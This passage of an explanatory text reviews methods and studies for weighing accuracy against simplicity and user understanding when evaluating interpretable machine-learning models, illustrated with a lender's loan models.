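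Correlated measures can unintentionally skew a combined score. Suppose the lender adds fidelity as a fourth measure, and the three models score 85%, 91% and 95%. These figures scale to 0, 0.6 and 1, the same as the accuracies. If all four measures have equal weight, accuracy and fidelity together make up half the score. A beat C by 0.53 to 0.33 on three equally weighted measures, but loses by 0.40 to 0.50 on four. The lender may still want both accuracy and fidelity, since they measure different things. It should then choose a combined weight for the pair and divide it between them.

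### Ranking over several metrics

Ranking removes the need for a common scale. A comes third on accuracy, first on simplicity and second on officers' answers, for a total of 6. B's total is 5 and C's is 7, so B, with the lowest total, comes first. But ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, and C's total would still be 7 if its accuracy rose to 99%. Adding ranks also gives every measure the same weight, so correlated measures still count twice.

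Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, ranked five methods of extracting rules from neural networks. They trained networks on 15 data sets and scored each method's rules on eight metrics:

- **Completeness:** cases covered by the rules / all cases.
- **Correctness** and **fidelity**, the rules' accuracy and their agreement with the network.
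- **Robustness:** how well the rules' predictions withstand small random changes to the input.
- **Fraction of classes:** classes that at least one rule predicts / all classes.
- **Number of rules**, **average rule length** and **fraction overlap**, three of the measures of size and overlap described earlier.

For each data set, they applied the Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. If k methods are ranked on n metrics, and R is a method's total rank, the statistic is

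12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × (sum of R² over all methods) − 3 × n × (k + 1).

The Friedman statistic is zero when all the rank totals are equal and grows as they move apart. For the three loan models it is 12/36 × (36 + 25 + 49) − 36 = 0.67, which is far too small to be evidence that one model is consistently the best.

Vilone and Longo found a difference at the 5% level on only one data set, where a method called REFNE came out worst. One such result in 15 tests is about what chance would produce. They conclude that no method was consistently superior.

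That doesn't mean the methods were equally good. These are the results for two of them on a data set of images of the 26 capital letters:

| Metric | C4.5Rule-PANE | RxREN |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 79.8% | 4.3% |
| Correctness | 69.0% | 4.0% |
| Robustness | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Number of rules | 13,826 | 1 |
| Average rule length | 15.2 | 1 |

RxREN's single rule gives the same letter for every image, so it is right about as often as a random guess, but it is very short and its output hardly ever changes. C4.5Rule-PANE imitates the network far better, but nobody could read its rules. Its good ranks on some metrics offset its bad ranks on others, and the test found no significant difference between the five methods (p = 0.35).

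On a data set of chess positions, REFNE extracted no rules. Its fidelity was zero, but its rule count, rule length and overlap were also zero, and its robustness was a perfect 1.0. Here too the test found no significant difference (p = 0.54). A method that extracts no rules should be excluded before the methods are ranked.

Vilone and Longo also ran one Friedman test on all the data sets together and reported a statistic of −1414. This must be an error, because the statistic can't be negative.

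Their metrics overlap, as in the loan example. Fidelity and correctness were strongly correlated, which Vilone and Longo attributed to the accuracy of most of the networks, so a method that ranks well on one tends to rank well on the other. An earlier comparison, *A comparative analysis of rule-based, model-agnostic methods for explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), used four extraction methods and six metrics and reached the opposite conclusion, that such metrics can help identify superior methods. The conclusion may therefore depend on which methods and metrics researchers include.

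### Pareto fronts and priorities

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. *Cambrian Explosion Algorithm for Multi-Objective Association Rules Mining* (2022) prefers the Pareto front to weighted sums because suitable weights can be difficult and time-consuming to find.

A, B and C are all on the front, since each is best on at least one measure. Suppose a fourth model, D, has 84% accuracy, 14 conditions and 90% correct answers from officers. B is better on all three measures, so the lender can discard D without choosing any weights. The front doesn't help the lender choose between A, B and C.

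A model can be on the Pareto front without having the highest weighted average for any choice of weights. Suppose model X scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on simplicity, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.4 on both. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, so Z is on the front. But its weighted average is always 0.4, while the better of X and Y always gets at least 0.5. A lender who wanted a balanced model could find Z by looking at the front, but not by adjusting the weights.

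The Pareto front can also include models that nobody should use, such as "always approve", which is on the front because no model has fewer conditions. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) also warns about very small, inaccurate classifiers. It compares the Pareto approach with a lexicographic one, which ranks the measures by priority and compares models on the second measure only if they are about equally good on the first. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that the lexicographic approach is simpler than choosing weights, because the user only has to set a tolerance for "about equally good", typically between 0.01 and 0.05.

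That range is wide enough to change which model the lender chooses. If accuracy comes first and simplicity second, the lender keeps every model whose accuracy is within the tolerance of C's 88% and picks the one with the fewest conditions. The lender would pick C with a tolerance of one percentage point, B with two points, and A with five.

The tolerance should account for sampling error. If the lender measured accuracy on 100 applicants, the gap between B and C is only two applicants, and another sample could easily reverse it. A chance difference of one applicant can also put a model on a Pareto front or remove it.

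### Fidelity, speed and trust in explanations of text

User results don't always agree with computed measures, or with each other. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared explanations of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They scored the explanations by formula, then tested four of them with 42 people. Two were global surrogates, a logistic regression shown as word weights and a decision tree shown as rules. The other two were LIME's weights and Anchors' rules for individual reviews.

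Participants classified reviews with and without explanations. They also rated the explanations for one review from 1 to 5 and chose the explanation they trusted most for another. The fidelity values in the table are for surrogates with 10,000 words as features. Cesarini and colleagues did not compute fidelity for LIME or Anchors.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Satisfaction | Most trusted (39 people) |
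|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99% | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 76% | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | – | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | – | 2.55 | 2 |

Logistic regression outperforms the decision tree on these three measures. But when Cesarini and colleagues measured usefulness by response time, rules did better than word weights and Anchors did best, though only one person trusted Anchors most. A single score would therefore depend heavily on the weight given to speed.

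Cesarini and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations are more faithful than rules. The choice of classifier, a linear support vector machine, probably explains much of this. It adds up word weights much as logistic regression does, so logistic regression could imitate it almost perfectly. Rules might do better at imitating a classifier that relies on combinations of words.

The response times are also hard to interpret, because Cesarini and colleagues do not report how often people classified the reviews correctly. The decision-tree explanation gave instructions on when to "choose positive" or "choose negative", so people could have saved time by following them without reading the review carefully, even when the classifier was wrong.

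### Readable rules for financial decisions

A more direct way to compare simplicity with accuracy is to simplify one model in stages. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that multiplies features together, each raised to a power. One example of a formula for the risk of credit-card default is

c × utilisation^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4.

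Utilisation is the share of available credit that someone uses. A positive power means that a higher value increases the risk, and a larger power means a stronger effect. The team turned equations like this into four simpler forms:

1. The **pruned equation** keeps only the features with the largest powers.
2. The **directional rule** keeps only the direction of each effect: "Predict default when utilisation is high, months employed is low and age is low."
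3. The **scorecard** turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition and gives points in proportion to the powers. The strongest condition gets 5 points, so the others get 0.9/1.4 × 5 ≈ 3 and 0.4/1.4 × 5 ≈ 1.
4. The **tally** gives each condition one point.

Someone who isn't young and has high utilisation and short employment gets 8 points on the scorecard and 2 on the tally. The thresholds are 6 and 2, so both forms predict default.

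The team measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every cut-off. Ranking cases at random would score about the base rate, the share of cases that are defaults or frauds.

| Form | Loan default | Account fraud | Credit-card default | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.647 | 0.380 | 0.677 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.377 | 0.675 |
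| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.381 | 0.621 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.017 |
| Base rate | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.221 | 0.002 |

Pruning barely reduced predictive performance, even though it cut the loan equation shown to readers from 42 features to seven. Replacing numbers with yes-or-no conditions reduced performance much more. Lumadjeng and colleagues always split a feature at its median (or at the midpoint if it had only two values), so better thresholds might have made this drop smaller.

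They then showed the four simpler forms of the loan and account-fraud models to 36 people. For every form, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given feature condition affected the prediction. People also found all three rule forms easier to understand than the pruned equation. Their preferences for practical use depended on their profession:

| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals (14) | AI researchers (20) |
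|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

Pooling everyone's choices would hide this split. Assuming each person made one choice for each of the two models, the scorecard and tally together received about 54% of all choices, mainly because the sample contained more AI researchers. A bank choosing a form for its risk staff would draw the wrong conclusion from that figure.

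Lumadjeng and colleagues also plotted each form's gain in perceived ease against its loss in PR-AUC, both relative to the pruned equation. The directional rule had a large gain in ease and a smaller loss in PR-AUC than the scorecard or tally. Its loss was only 0.008 for account fraud, but 0.243 for loan default. Participants did not see these figures, so we cannot tell from their preferences how much accuracy they would give up for an easier rule.

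The comprehension scores are also weak evidence of whether people could use the rules, because the question was about the direction of an effect, which every form shows. Applying the directional rule would be much harder. It reads as if all its conditions must hold, but the classifier behind it combines the exact feature values, so a very high value on one feature can make up for a low value on another. Like a fuzzy rule shown only in words, it also doesn't specify how large a value must be to count as "high". A simulation task would probably have shown clearer differences between the forms.

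### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

All these methods of combining measures assume that the lender may have to give up some accuracy to get a model people can understand. Rudin disputes this. Her argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proposes that when this set is large, it is reasonable to expect it to contain models with other desirable properties, such as interpretability. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explain why it might often be large:

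1. Outcomes are noisy. Two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay, and no model can predict this from the records.
2. A complex model tends to fit the noise in its training data, so analysts who test on new cases choose a simpler type of model.
3. Among simpler models, a larger fraction perform close to the best. This fraction is the Rashomon ratio.
4. If there are many good models, and every complex model has a simpler one that behaves almost identically, some of those simpler models will also be good.

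*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that a large Rashomon set and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally don't occur together. This conclusion assumes that there is enough noise and that simple models can approximate complex ones. Both assumptions are plausible for predicting loan repayment, but less plausible for recognising animals in photographs, where the labels are seldom in doubt and a short set of rules about pixels would approximate a complex model poorly.

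On a data set of home-equity loans, Babbar and colleagues' program returned 542 small decision trees, of which 528 scored within 0.01 of the best possible tree on a combination of error and size. A lender could let its officers choose whichever of those 528 they find clearest, with almost no loss in score. But even the best tree may be less accurate than the best black box.

Comparisons with black boxes give mixed results. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve per feature reached 0.900. The paper describes this gap as a real loss in performance due to interpretability and argues that using the black box with explanations works well. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its own neural network, which its developers also consider interpretable, outperformed standard interpretable models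 on nearly all the data sets they tried.

Other studies found that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which decision trees and lists were less accurate than ensembles, though the loss was limited. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), an inspectable model averaged 82.88% accuracy on 55 data sets, within 0.2% of the black box it was derived from.

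These studies disagree partly because they use "interpretable" for very different models. The inspectable model predicts with a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, and readers can see the weight of every past case. They may still not know why one case counts more than another, because a neural network determines which cases are similar. The financial equation was transparent from the start, yet turning it into a directional rule reduced its PR-AUC for loan default from 0.885 to 0.642. Making a model fully visible may barely reduce its predictive performance, even when putting it in a form that people find easy to read reduces performance a lot.

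Accuracy also depends on the learning method. Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons in which trees built one split at a time were, on average, one or two percentage points less accurate than the best trees of the same kind, and on some data sets ten points less accurate. Someone who compares a black box with a quickly built tree may therefore blame interpretability for accuracy that was lost through a poor search. Better searches take longer, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, uses the term "interpretability tax" for the extra training time of methods that optimise for simplicity.

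The evidence supports Rudin's claim that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable, at least for tabular data, but it doesn't show that readable models will always be as accurate as black boxes. A lender can measure any difference on its own data by training a strong black box and several carefully optimised readable models, then comparing them on the same test cases.

### What an evaluation report should state

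Cesarini and colleagues organised their comparison using a framework by Sokol and Flach, which groups criteria for explanations into functional, operational, usability, safety and validation requirements. A shared checklist like this makes it easier to see what a study left out. When an evaluation combines several measures, other researchers also need enough detail to recalculate the result with different weights. The table shows what the lender could report about its three models.

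| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and readers | Surrogates for the network, for loan officers checking its decisions |
| Test data and baseline | 100 past applications not used in training; approving everyone is 80% accurate |
| Each measure separately, with its formula and margin of error | Accuracy, fidelity, total conditions and officers' correct answers for A, B and C |
| Normalisation and weights, and when the team chose them | Min–max; one-third each; chosen before the test |
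| How far the weights can change before the winner does | B wins unless accuracy has more than about 69% of the weight and the other two measures share the rest equally |
| Models left out or disqualified | D, because B dominates it; "always approve", because it fails the minimum accuracy |
| Participants, exclusions and results by group | Number of officers recruited and analysed, with new and experienced staff reported separately |
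| Exact questions and displays | The simulation questions, the text of the rules and whether officers saw each model's accuracy |

A reader who cares mostly about accuracy could use the separate figures to choose C, even though the lender chose B. If the lender published only B's score of 0.78, nobody could check its choice or compare B with a model from another study.
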